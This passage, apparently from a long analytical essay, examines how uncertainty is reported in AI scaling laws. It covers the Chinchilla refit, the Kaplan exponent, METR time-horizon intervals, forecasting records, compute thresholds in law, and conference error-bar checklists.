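| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 4.0 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.457 | 0.513 (0.018) | 3.1 |

The correction raised the floor E and made the data penalty shrink faster with more data. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, DeepMind's values give a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97. The 0.05 gap is much larger than the usual variation between seeds.

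The corrected fit still supports the study's main conclusion that parameters and training data should grow at about the same rate. It moves the third method's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to one half and to the other two methods' exponents. The corrected 80% interval, about 0.49 to 0.54, overlaps the intervals from both other methods. The disagreement that Hoffmann and colleagues attributed to curvature and outliers came mostly from the optimiser.

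The correction also made the fit consistent with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original fitted values imply an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20.

The corrected interval still leaves a wide range of choices for larger models. At 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit. At the low end, that means a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, and at the high end, one with 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion. The published interval would have made the best size look almost certain.

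Rounding was a separate problem. The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this multiplies the data penalty by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or about 1.13, and adds 0.04 to the predicted loss. Besiroglu and colleagues scored each set of values by log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better. The printed values scored 562, the more precise ones 838 and the refit 880. Most of the poor fit visible in a plot therefore came from rounding.

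An error of 0.005 in β spoils the fit, even though β's standard error is 0.02, because β and B are uncertain together. If β rises by 0.02, B can rise by about 66% and leave the data penalty at 100 billion tokens unchanged, but changing β alone changes the penalty. A reader can't tell from separate intervals for β and B which pairs of values fit the data. To calculate the uncertainty of a forecast, the reader also needs the correlations between the fitted values, or the full set of bootstrap results. Besiroglu and colleagues used the correlations to test DeepMind's values, but their tables list only individual standard errors.

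### Why the usual fit gives no standard errors

Software for fitting a straight line normally prints a standard error beside the slope, but the usual method of fitting a scaling law returns only five parameter values and a measure of the remaining mismatch with the data. The researcher has to calculate any uncertainty interval separately.

That calculation is awkward because each fit involves many searches. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a search from each of 4,500 starting points, a grid of five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, and kept the best result.

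Repeating the full search for each of 4,000 resamples would take 18 million individual searches. If each took a hundredth of a second, the job would take 50 hours on one processor, or about 75 minutes with 100 resamples. Either job requires little computation compared with training language models, but enough to make shortcuts attractive.

A shortcut can be safe if the optimiser runs until it finds the minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid for their resamples. They switched to a related optimiser, BFGS, and found that it still came very close to the minimum.

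According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, some recent papers fit the formula with SciPy's curve_fit function instead of the usual optimiser. This function minimises squared errors and returns approximate variances and correlations for the fitted values, so standard errors take no extra work. The paper compares the two methods on forecasts for models with up to 1,024 times as much compute as those in the fit, and curve_fit was only a little less accurate. Its average error, in units of 10⁻⁵, was 10.6 on one set of held-out runs and 9.9 on another, compared with 9.0 and 9.8 for the usual method.

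Standard errors of this kind rely on the approximation that uncertainty is symmetrical and that the fit worsens in the same simple way in every direction from the best fit. This can fail for scaling laws. With the refitted value of 2,085 for B and a standard error of 1,293, a symmetrical 95% interval would run from about −450 to 4,600, but a negative B would mean that more data makes a model worse. Calculating the interval for the logarithm of B avoids impossible values, but the approximation can still miss a very different curve that fits nearly as well.

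### Different curves that fit the same runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this matters for forecasts. They used four published data sets: the 123 recovered DeepMind runs, 133 runs that others had recovered from figures in Meta's Llama 3 report, 149 runs from Apple, and the 81 smaller Delphi runs. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to each data set in the usual way, from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other values of the formula's constants that fitted the same runs at least as well and gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter.

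The curves found in the search implied amounts of compute for the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 in the data set where the curves agreed most and 146 in the one where they agreed least. The search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges may be wider.

The same differences look smaller when measured in loss. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.178. A factor of 14 in compute changes this part by a factor of 1.6, and a factor of 146 changes it by a factor of 2.4. Near Chinchilla's fitted loss, these changes are about 0.06 and 0.09 nats, or 3% and 5% of the total loss. A team could consider a loss forecast with that much error accurate and still be badly wrong about how much compute it needs to reach a target.

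Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting method. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best one. They rewrote the formula so that raising any of its five parameters can only raise the predicted losses of the runs in the fit. Within a block of possible parameter values, setting all five to their minimum gives the lowest prediction for each run, and setting all five to their maximum gives the highest. If some measured losses lie far outside those limits, no curve in the block can fit well, and the search can discard the block. It then splits the remaining blocks and repeats.

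This method showed that the usual fits had a mismatch 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Using more starting points did not always help. On the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 points found a better fit than one from 3,125.

The method they tested may have the same problem that affected DeepMind. Their formula averages the mismatch over the runs, and they used SciPy's optimiser with its default settings. If their code follows the formula exactly, the optimiser stopping too early could account for some of the gap between the usual fits and the best ones.

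These ranges are not confidence intervals, because the cut-off is simply the quality of the usual fit. Ordinary statistics gives a rough comparison. In a least-squares fit with n runs and p fitted values, a 95% interval for the height of the curve at one point includes every curve whose sum of squared errors is at most

1 + t²/(n − p)

times the minimum, where t is the same multiplier as in a prediction interval. For 81 to 149 runs and five fitted values, the limit is 3% to 5% above the minimum. A usual fit that is 2% above the minimum therefore sets a stricter cut-off than a 95% interval would, and the range of curves around it may be too narrow. A fit that is 180% above the minimum admits many curves that the data should rule out. The usual fit does not minimise squared errors, so these limits are only a guide, but they suggest that the factors of 14 and 146 should not be read as the uncertainty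 in a well-optimised fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also constructed a case in which poor optimisation plays almost no part. They generated ten losses from a known curve, added 2% noise and fitted a power law with a floor. Two fits differed in mismatch by less than 0.12%, but the amounts of compute they implied differed by a factor of 75 when extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data. With ten points and three fitted values, a properly calculated 95% least-squares interval allows mismatch up to about 80% above the minimum, so it would easily include both curves. An interval based on a standard error calculated around only one curve might not include the other.

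The example also shows an error that no interval from the fit can cover. The curve behind the data combined two power laws, with the exponent changing from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the range, and the fitted formula cannot reproduce that shape. At 300 times the largest compute, every fit within 1% of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. The true loss, calculated from Mlodozeniec and Frei's formula for the curve, is 0.045. They had searched all the fits in that group and proved the limits of the range, but the true loss was far outside it because the fitted formula was wrong.

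Each loss in their four real data sets comes from a single training run. They point out that a different seed could change both the best-fitting curve and which other curves fit nearly as well. A bootstrap over runs captures some of this variation, because seed noise adds to the residuals, but it can't detect errors caused by a choice shared by all the runs, such as a learning-rate rule that suits small models better than large ones.

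### Error bars for one step of a study

Some recent papers report intervals that cover only one source of uncertainty. Kricheli and colleagues compared two ways of planning the small runs for a scaling law, one using 12 fixed ratios of tokens to parameters and the other a grid of ten model sizes and 12 amounts of data. They fitted four formulas to runs on five text collections, repeated each fit with 30 seeds and tested the results on held-out models. The typical error was 0.237 (95% interval 0.233 to 0.241) for the fixed ratios and 0.156 (0.154 to 0.158) for the grid.

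The seeds changed only the starting points of the curve fitting, so all 30 fits used the same losses from the same training runs. Kricheli and colleagues label the result an "optimizer-noise interval". The interval shows that the fitting software gives consistent answers, which is worth knowing after the Chinchilla case, but not how much the errors would change if someone trained the models again.

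Such an interval can also narrow without any new evidence about the models. With 3,000 seeds instead of 30, it would be ten times narrower, even though the training runs were the same.

The same issue affects Kricheli and colleagues' main result. The grid did better in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons, or 97.3%, with a 95% interval of 96.4% to 98.0%. The 1,500 comparisons are 50 combinations of text collection, formula and training stage, each repeated with 30 fitting seeds. They state that the interval reflects "fitting variability only". If each combination is counted once, the grid had the lower average error in 49 of 50, and the same type of interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. Even this is probably too narrow, because the 50 combinations share only five text collections and reuse the same training runs. The grid's advantage in these experiments is still clear, but its size is less certain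 than the printed interval suggests.

In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) studied whether it is better to train on many images or to repeat a smaller set. In self-distillation, an image model learns to match the output of a second, gradually changing copy of itself. The team fitted four formulas to runs with up to 50 million image presentations and used them to predict the accuracy of longer runs. To get an interval for the average prediction error, they resampled the longer runs 10,000 times and left the fitted curves unchanged.

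These are the results for two of their seven image collections, in percentage points of accuracy. Maxar contains satellite images, and nuPlan contains images from driving.

| Formula | Maxar: average error (95% interval) | nuPlan: average error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 1.16 (0.92–1.42) | 0.28 (0.20–0.37) |
| Compute, number of images and repetition | 0.93 (0.56–1.37) | 2.00 (1.39–2.64) |

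The intervals measure how much the average error depends on which longer runs were in the test. Barseghyan and colleagues, who trained every model with a single seed, state that the intervals do not include uncertainty from training seeds or from fitting the formulas. The intervals therefore do not show how the forecasts would change if the team had fitted the formulas to a slightly different set of shorter runs.

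That omission matters most for nuPlan. The more complex formula had an average error of 0.08 points on the runs used to fit it, but its error on the longer runs was 25 times larger. The formula may have the wrong shape, or the shorter runs may not have determined its fitted values well. Refitting the formula to resamples of the shorter runs would help separate these explanations, because the forecasts would vary widely if the fitted values were poorly determined.

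For Maxar, the two intervals overlap, but one formula may still have performed better than the other. The team used the same resampled runs for every formula, so it could have calculated the difference in error for each resample and reported an interval for that difference. If one formula were slightly better on nearly every run, this interval could exclude zero even though the separate intervals overlap.

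The resampling also treats the longer runs as independent, though some are not. To save compute, the team trained one model at a constant learning rate, copied it at several points, and put each copy through its own final phase. Results for 100 million and 200 million presentations can therefore come from models that shared most of their early training, so an unlucky start would affect them all. Resampling whole groups of related runs, instead of single results, would account for this and probably give wider intervals.

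## Effects on training decisions, forecasts and policy

To show that missing error bars made people overconfident about AI in a particular decision, a critic would have to show that the decision relied on a fitted number and that a proper interval would have been wide enough to change it. In the best-known case, the large language models of 2020 to 2022, developers did use a fitted exponent, but an interval would probably not have helped them.

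### Models too large for their data

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.73 for how model size should grow with compute, but gave no uncertainty interval. The exponent implies that ten times the compute should go to a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They advised spending extra compute "primarily on larger models".

Porian and colleagues write that this law "was influential in determining the size of GPT-3 and several subsequent models". Not all of their citations support this, since one is the Megatron-LM paper, which came out in 2019, before the Kaplan study. Developers also did not follow the formula closely. Several of the largest models of the period trained on about 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of size.

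The table compares the sizes of three of these models with the best size for the same compute, first by the Kaplan formula and then by the corrected Chinchilla fit from Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column divides the compute each model used by the compute needed to reach the same loss, according to the corrected fit.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Best size (Kaplan) | Best size (corrected fit) | Compute used / needed |
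|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 520 billion | 53 billion | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 730 billion | 67 billion | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1,080 billion | 89 billion | 2.9 |

All three models are much smaller than the Kaplan formula recommends and much larger than the corrected fit recommends. If OpenAI had followed the formula exactly, GPT-3 would have had about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. By the corrected fit, it would have used about 5.5 times as much compute as necessary, compared with 1.6 times for the actual GPT-3.

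These figures are rough because the corrected fit describes DeepMind's models and text, not OpenAI's or Nvidia's. They also leave out the computation needed to use the models after training. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about 3.3 times as much computation per token as one with 53 billion.

The Kaplan study encouraged developers to build large models and train them on relatively little text. We can only guess how much of each model's size was due to the study's exponent and how much to motives such as wanting to have the largest model.

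### Why an interval would have excluded the right answer

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 0.73 exponent in their own set-up, getting 0.717 with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.72. An interval this narrow in the original paper would have made its advice look more certain, and the later value of about 0.5 would have fallen far outside it.

GPT-3 used about 12,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in Porian and colleagues' fits. In an extrapolation that large, changing the exponent from 0.71 to 0.72 changes the predicted best model size by about 10%. Changing it from 0.717 to 0.497, their value after all the corrections, changes the predicted size by a factor of about 8.

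The error came from choices that affected small models more than large ones. One was that the Kaplan study left the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token, out of its compute count. That layer makes up most of a very small model but only a minor part of a large one. Leaving it out cuts the smallest model in the reproduction from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million, but the largest only from 902 million to 826 million. Small models therefore seemed to be much smaller and use much less compute than they did, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute.

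The learning-rate warm-up had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warm-up steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models would have done best with less training than that, so the warm-up made them train for longer than was efficient. Once models were large enough for this not to matter, the best number of tokens rose only slowly, and it seemed best to use nearly all additional compute to train larger models.

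Repeating the runs with new seeds would have repeated both errors. The quality of the fit did not reveal them either. On one text collection, the power law explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size in the close copy of the Kaplan set-up (R² of 0.999), compared with 99.7% in the corrected set-up.

The original paper did contain signs of trouble. Kaplan and colleagues lowered their unadjusted exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step. This single correction changed the result by 0.15, about 15 times the width of the interval from the reproduction. But even a range from 0.73 to 0.88 would have excluded 0.5. A plot in the paper was more informative. It showed that for many budgets the best number of steps was close to or below the 3,000 warm-up steps.

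Agreement between studies was also misleading. Henighan and colleagues found roughly the same exponent for images, video and mathematics, which looked like confirmation. According to Porian and colleagues, that study had the same problems with counting and warm-up.

Larger experiments would have been more useful than repeats, because as models grow, the last layer uses a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the whole run, and tuning matters less. Varying the training set-up, as Porian and colleagues did to find the causes, would also have worked.

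Estimates from different set-ups still differ by more than the reported intervals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 collection, above Porian and colleagues' final interval of 0.49 to 0.54. DeepSeek attributed its higher value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once.

### Work that used the faulty Chinchilla fit

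The fitting error that made one of the Chinchilla paper's intervals far too narrow also distorted the fitted values, and other researchers used those values in their own work. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced their refit in 2024, they wrote that "many of these results may need to be revised".

They named seven examples. Three came from their own organisation, Epoch AI: an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers, an analysis of the trade-off between training costs and running costs, and an attempt to predict benchmark scores from model and data size. Outside Epoch, Sardana and colleagues had used the values to decide how small a model should be if many people will use it, Faiz and colleagues to weigh a model's loss against the carbon emissions of training it, and Corrêa and colleagues to choose the size and training time of a small open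 model, TeenyTinyLlama. In a popular blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", the writer nostalgebraist had used the values to argue that developers might run out of text.

This reliance on a fitted law is documented, while the influence of the Kaplan exponent is looser. The announcement gives no revised figures for any of the seven, but the two sets of fitted values show how much a result could change.

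Suppose a developer wants a model half the size of Chinchilla with the same loss, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. With DeepMind's original values, the smaller model needs about 2.6 trillion training tokens and 8% less training compute than Chinchilla. With the refitted values, it needs about 3.6 trillion tokens and 30% more training compute than Chinchilla. The original fit therefore implied that the smaller model would save compute in both training and use. Under the refit, it saves compute only in use, though a developer who expects many users might still choose it.

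The argument about running out of text holds up better. For Gopher, the loss added by limited data falls from about 0.25 with DeepMind's printed values to 0.13 with the refitted ones, while the loss added by limited model size stays at about 0.05. Limited data still adds more loss than limited model size, but by a smaller margin.

The researchers used the fit's central values, which were wrong, so a wider interval alone would not have corrected any of these results. It might have made them more cautious about using the fit at all. The mismatch between the 70 tokens per parameter that the fit implied and the 20 that DeepMind used might have done the same, and anyone could have calculated that mismatch without an interval.

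### Claims that the laws are accurate

In a 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He added that "the scaling laws that predict this are accurate over many orders of magnitude".

Good evidence supports using scaling laws to extrapolate loss. Kaplan and colleagues reported some trends that span more than seven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. But these laws predict loss, not intelligence. With the Kaplan exponent of 0.05 for compute, three successive tenfold increases lower a loss of 3 by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26. The formula doesn't show how large the corresponding gains in intelligence are or whether they are equal, and an uncertainty interval on the exponent wouldn't show this either.

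Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher, made the more limited claim that scaling laws precisely predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be (quoted in Willison, 2023). He also called the laws "a powerful tool for driving investment", because research teams can propose projects that cost many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence of success. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?*, a 2025 article, also connects Altman's argument to the industry's spending on chips, data centres and nuclear power.

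Scaling laws plausibly encouraged this spending, but neither source traces a particular investment to a particular fitted curve, so it is impossible to calculate what an uncertainty interval would have changed. An investor would also need to know how much customers will pay for a model with lower loss, which no scaling law predicts.

### What happens to METR's intervals

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes uncertainty intervals with its best-known measurements, called time horizons, so readers can check whether others include the intervals when they quote the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. Like scaling-law estimates, time horizons come from fitted curves and people extrapolate them, but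 they are not scaling laws because they do not relate loss to compute.

METR fits the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To get an interval, METR resamples groups of similar tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the model's attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time.

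The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is about 11 times the lower. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, and had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

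Even these intervals omit some sources of error. METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. With the usual curve, better results can even lower the estimate. When the analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

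The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the published intervals don't include this uncertainty. METR still found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally kept the results inside those intervals, because the intervals include the largest source of error, the choice of tasks.

Some people who quote METR's time-horizon estimates include the interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and advised against taking the number literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The newsletter Natural20 had reported an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours for the same model and added that the interval "stretches up to 98 hours", without giving the lower end beside it. Between the two reports, METR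 corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR sometimes reports only the central estimate. The abstract of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 as around 110 minutes, with no interval.

News summaries can omit both an estimate's interval and its qualifications. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported the estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, and noted that METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology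 Review, reported that AI may be accelerating progress "by a factor of two". This version omits the interval and attributes the whole increase to AI. The interval matters because a year's progress at the old rate would take about nine months at 1.3 times the speed but only four at three times.

The same article says METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months. METR's January note gives the original study's long-run doubling time as six to seven months. In an update a week later, METR estimated this doubling time at about 196 days with both the old set of tasks and a larger one. Only the trend since 2023 comes close to four months, at 131 days with the larger set.

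These examples are too few to show how often people leave out the intervals when they quote results, but they fit a complaint from within METR. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph".

Omitting an interval matters more when comparing individual models than when estimating the trend. The time-horizon interval for Opus 4.5 spans about 15 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time, too wide to rank models with similar horizons. The trend is much more certain because it covers models with horizons ranging from seconds to hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The intervals for single models widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%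 in every version.

A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take a human 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

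METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer tasks, but describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and found that most were too low. This is evidence against the idea that missing error bars mainly encouraged hype. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

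Benjamin Todd's forecasts were higher than most. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

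This is strong evidence against the idea that forecasters were generally too optimistic, but a forecaster can be too pessimistic and still overconfident, because overconfidence means stating too narrow a range, whichever side the result falls on. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three results fell within the stated range and two were far above it. If the ranges were meant to contain the result 80% of the time, well-calibrated ranges would still miss two or more results in five about 26% of the time, so this record is weak evidence about whether they were too narrow.

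Todd attributes the misses to two mistakes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, and now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as one from 10% to 20%. Neither explanation involves intervals on scaling-law exponents, and an interval calculated around the older trend would not have prevented either mistake.

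In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By March, Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The measurement that prompted this change had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the whole range between those percentiles, so it was not enough on its own to show that the forecast was wrong. The speed of the rise, which came within three months of the previous record, was stronger evidence.

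There is also evidence of forecasts that are too high, but for a different quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's intervals have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction, too little to explain these gaps. The intervals describe uncertainty about performance on METR's kind of task, which is tidier than most real work.

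Todd and Naam can therefore both be right. Forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark results would improve, and people who use those results to judge AI's performance at ordinary work can overestimate that performance.

Long-range forecasts depend even more on assumptions outside the data. METR's January note discusses a model of AI timelines in which each doubling of the time horizon can be easier than the last. Changing how much easier each doubling gets moves the predicted date of the first AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on this parameter, so an interval calculated from past horizons would not capture most of the uncertainty.

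### Compute thresholds in law

Laws use scaling much more simply than developers do, by setting thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The US AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule that the government withdrew in 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold.

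According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), regulators rely on scaling laws to treat training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and potential for harm, and they examine models above a compute limit more closely. The paper calls this approach "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

A regulatory compute threshold depends only on the general direction of a scaling law, which is that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the lowest achievable loss is about 1.91 nats at 10^25 FLOP and 1.88 at 10^26. A different exponent would change the size of this gap, but the loss would still be lower at 10^26, and no published scaling law converts a difference of 0.03 nats into a probability of harm. An uncertainty interval on the exponent would therefore give a regulator no reason to prefer one threshold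 to the other.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised the use of compute as a proxy for risk in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports her argument that the relationship between the two is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

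*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways a model can become more capable without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can train it on a stronger model's outputs, fine-tune it (which usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute), or give it more computation each time someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this last method threatens the whole approach, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. Counting the extra computation would not easily solve this, because the total would depend on how each person uses the model. However, the paper notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

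Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds on narrower grounds. Their paper appeared about two months before Hooker's but addresses the same weakness. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure and treat the threshold as "one tool among many", a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, supplemented by tests of what a model can do. They also recommend studying "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for improvements in training methods.

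Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that treats the threshold as a measure of danger. It is weaker against a law that uses the threshold as a filter, as long as wrongly including a harmless model causes few problems and regulators have another way to find dangerous models below the limit. To judge a filter, regulators would need its error rates, meaning how many models below the threshold have dangerous capabilities and how many above it do not. They could not get these rates from better error bars on loss curves.

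Forecast uncertainty matters more directly when a regulator plans its workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Both figures are medians, so an agency that hires only enough staff for the median has, by the paper's estimates, an even chance of being understaffed.

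## Proposed reporting standards and how far they are followed

Conferences can refuse to publish papers that don't report uncertainty. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors about error bars since 2021, but it lets them answer "no" if they give a reason. Researchers who study scaling laws have proposed more specific standards, but authors can ignore these without penalty.

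### What NeurIPS asks

NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the final paper.

In 2021, the NeurIPS checklist had one line on statistics, about whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. The 2026 guidelines are much more detailed. Authors should state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them and what they assumed. They should also avoid symmetrical error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

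Another question covers computing resources. Authors should disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments needed, for example on failed runs that they left out. The disclosure could alert readers to missing runs in a scaling study, but authors do not have to describe what those runs showed.

Authors can easily justify answering "no" to the question about error bars on the NeurIPS checklist. NeurIPS's example of a proper reason is that error bars would be "too computationally expensive", and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will take a "no" badly when the question is whether a paper's claims match its results or whether others can reproduce those results, but it gives no such warning about error bars. It also tells authors that reviewers will treat the checklist as one factor in their decision, but in its guidance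 for reviewers it only invites them to "feel free to use" it.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for several language-processing conferences, took much of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS version. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a conference in the same field, has a more useful item. For any result that involves several experiments, authors should give the exact number of training runs and summary statistics such as the variance or error bars. Readers of a scaling study could compare the number of runs with the number of points in the plot.

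### How the Chinchilla paper answered

When the DeepMind team published the Chinchilla study at NeurIPS in 2022, it answered "No" to the question on error bars. It explained that it had no repeated runs because large models are expensive to train, and added that "the clear & predictable trends suggest the noise is very small".

Cost does not explain why the team repeated none of its small runs. The argument that noise is low is stronger, because a close fit limits how much the losses can vary between seeds, and most later studies have found little variation. But low noise in the losses does not make every conclusion precise. Even the corrected fit left a wide range for the best number of tokens per parameter at larger compute budgets.

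The paper reported intervals for its exponents, but one was about 50 times too narrow because of the optimiser error. The 2021 question focused on seeds, so it gave nobody a reason to check that interval. The current guidelines might not have helped either, because they require authors to explain how they calculated their error bars, and the DeepMind team had already described its resampling.

The team also answered "No" to the question about releasing code and data, because both were "proprietary", but wrote that it had given clear instructions for reproducing the scaling method. Those instructions were not enough to reveal the optimiser error, which was discovered only after Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the runs' data from a figure.

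### Why accepting a reason can leave practice unchanged

Reporting uncertainty can require new training runs, but a team can explain its absence in one sentence. Since almost every team that trains large models can truthfully cite the cost of these runs, a rule that accepts this reason gives them little incentive to change.

The single question about error bars also covers items that need very different amounts of compute. Repeating the largest runs takes a lot, but a parameter interval or a prediction interval needs no new training. A team can answer "no" because it didn't repeat the runs, and leave out the intervals too. Separate questions about repeated runs, fitted values and forecasts would prevent this, because limited compute would justify a "no" only for the repeated runs.

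The checklist rule does put the reason on record. Without it, readers would not know that the DeepMind team inferred low noise from the smoothness of its trends.

In *standard error of what now*, machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) argues that the NeurIPS checklist's rules on error bars have become too elaborate. He considers the original line reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable. But he sees no evidence that the later additions improve papers, and he points out that NeurIPS called the checklist "experimental" without setting up a control group. He also doubts that error bars help when a test has only 15 questions and readers can look at the answers themselves.

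That last objection does not apply to scaling laws, because nobody can judge an exponent by looking at it. Recht's complaint about code is more relevant. NeurIPS asks authors to describe the assumptions behind their error bars but does not require them to release their code. Recht attributes this to the large share of papers from companies.

These rules don't apply to technical reports that companies never submit to a conference. OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* itself, and the report plots the loss forecast without giving a figure for the error. When companies add error bars to evaluation results, the bars usually show standard errors, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. If errors are normally distributed, a range of one standard error on each side of the estimate contains the true value only about 68% of the time,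 and a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

### A checklist for scaling laws

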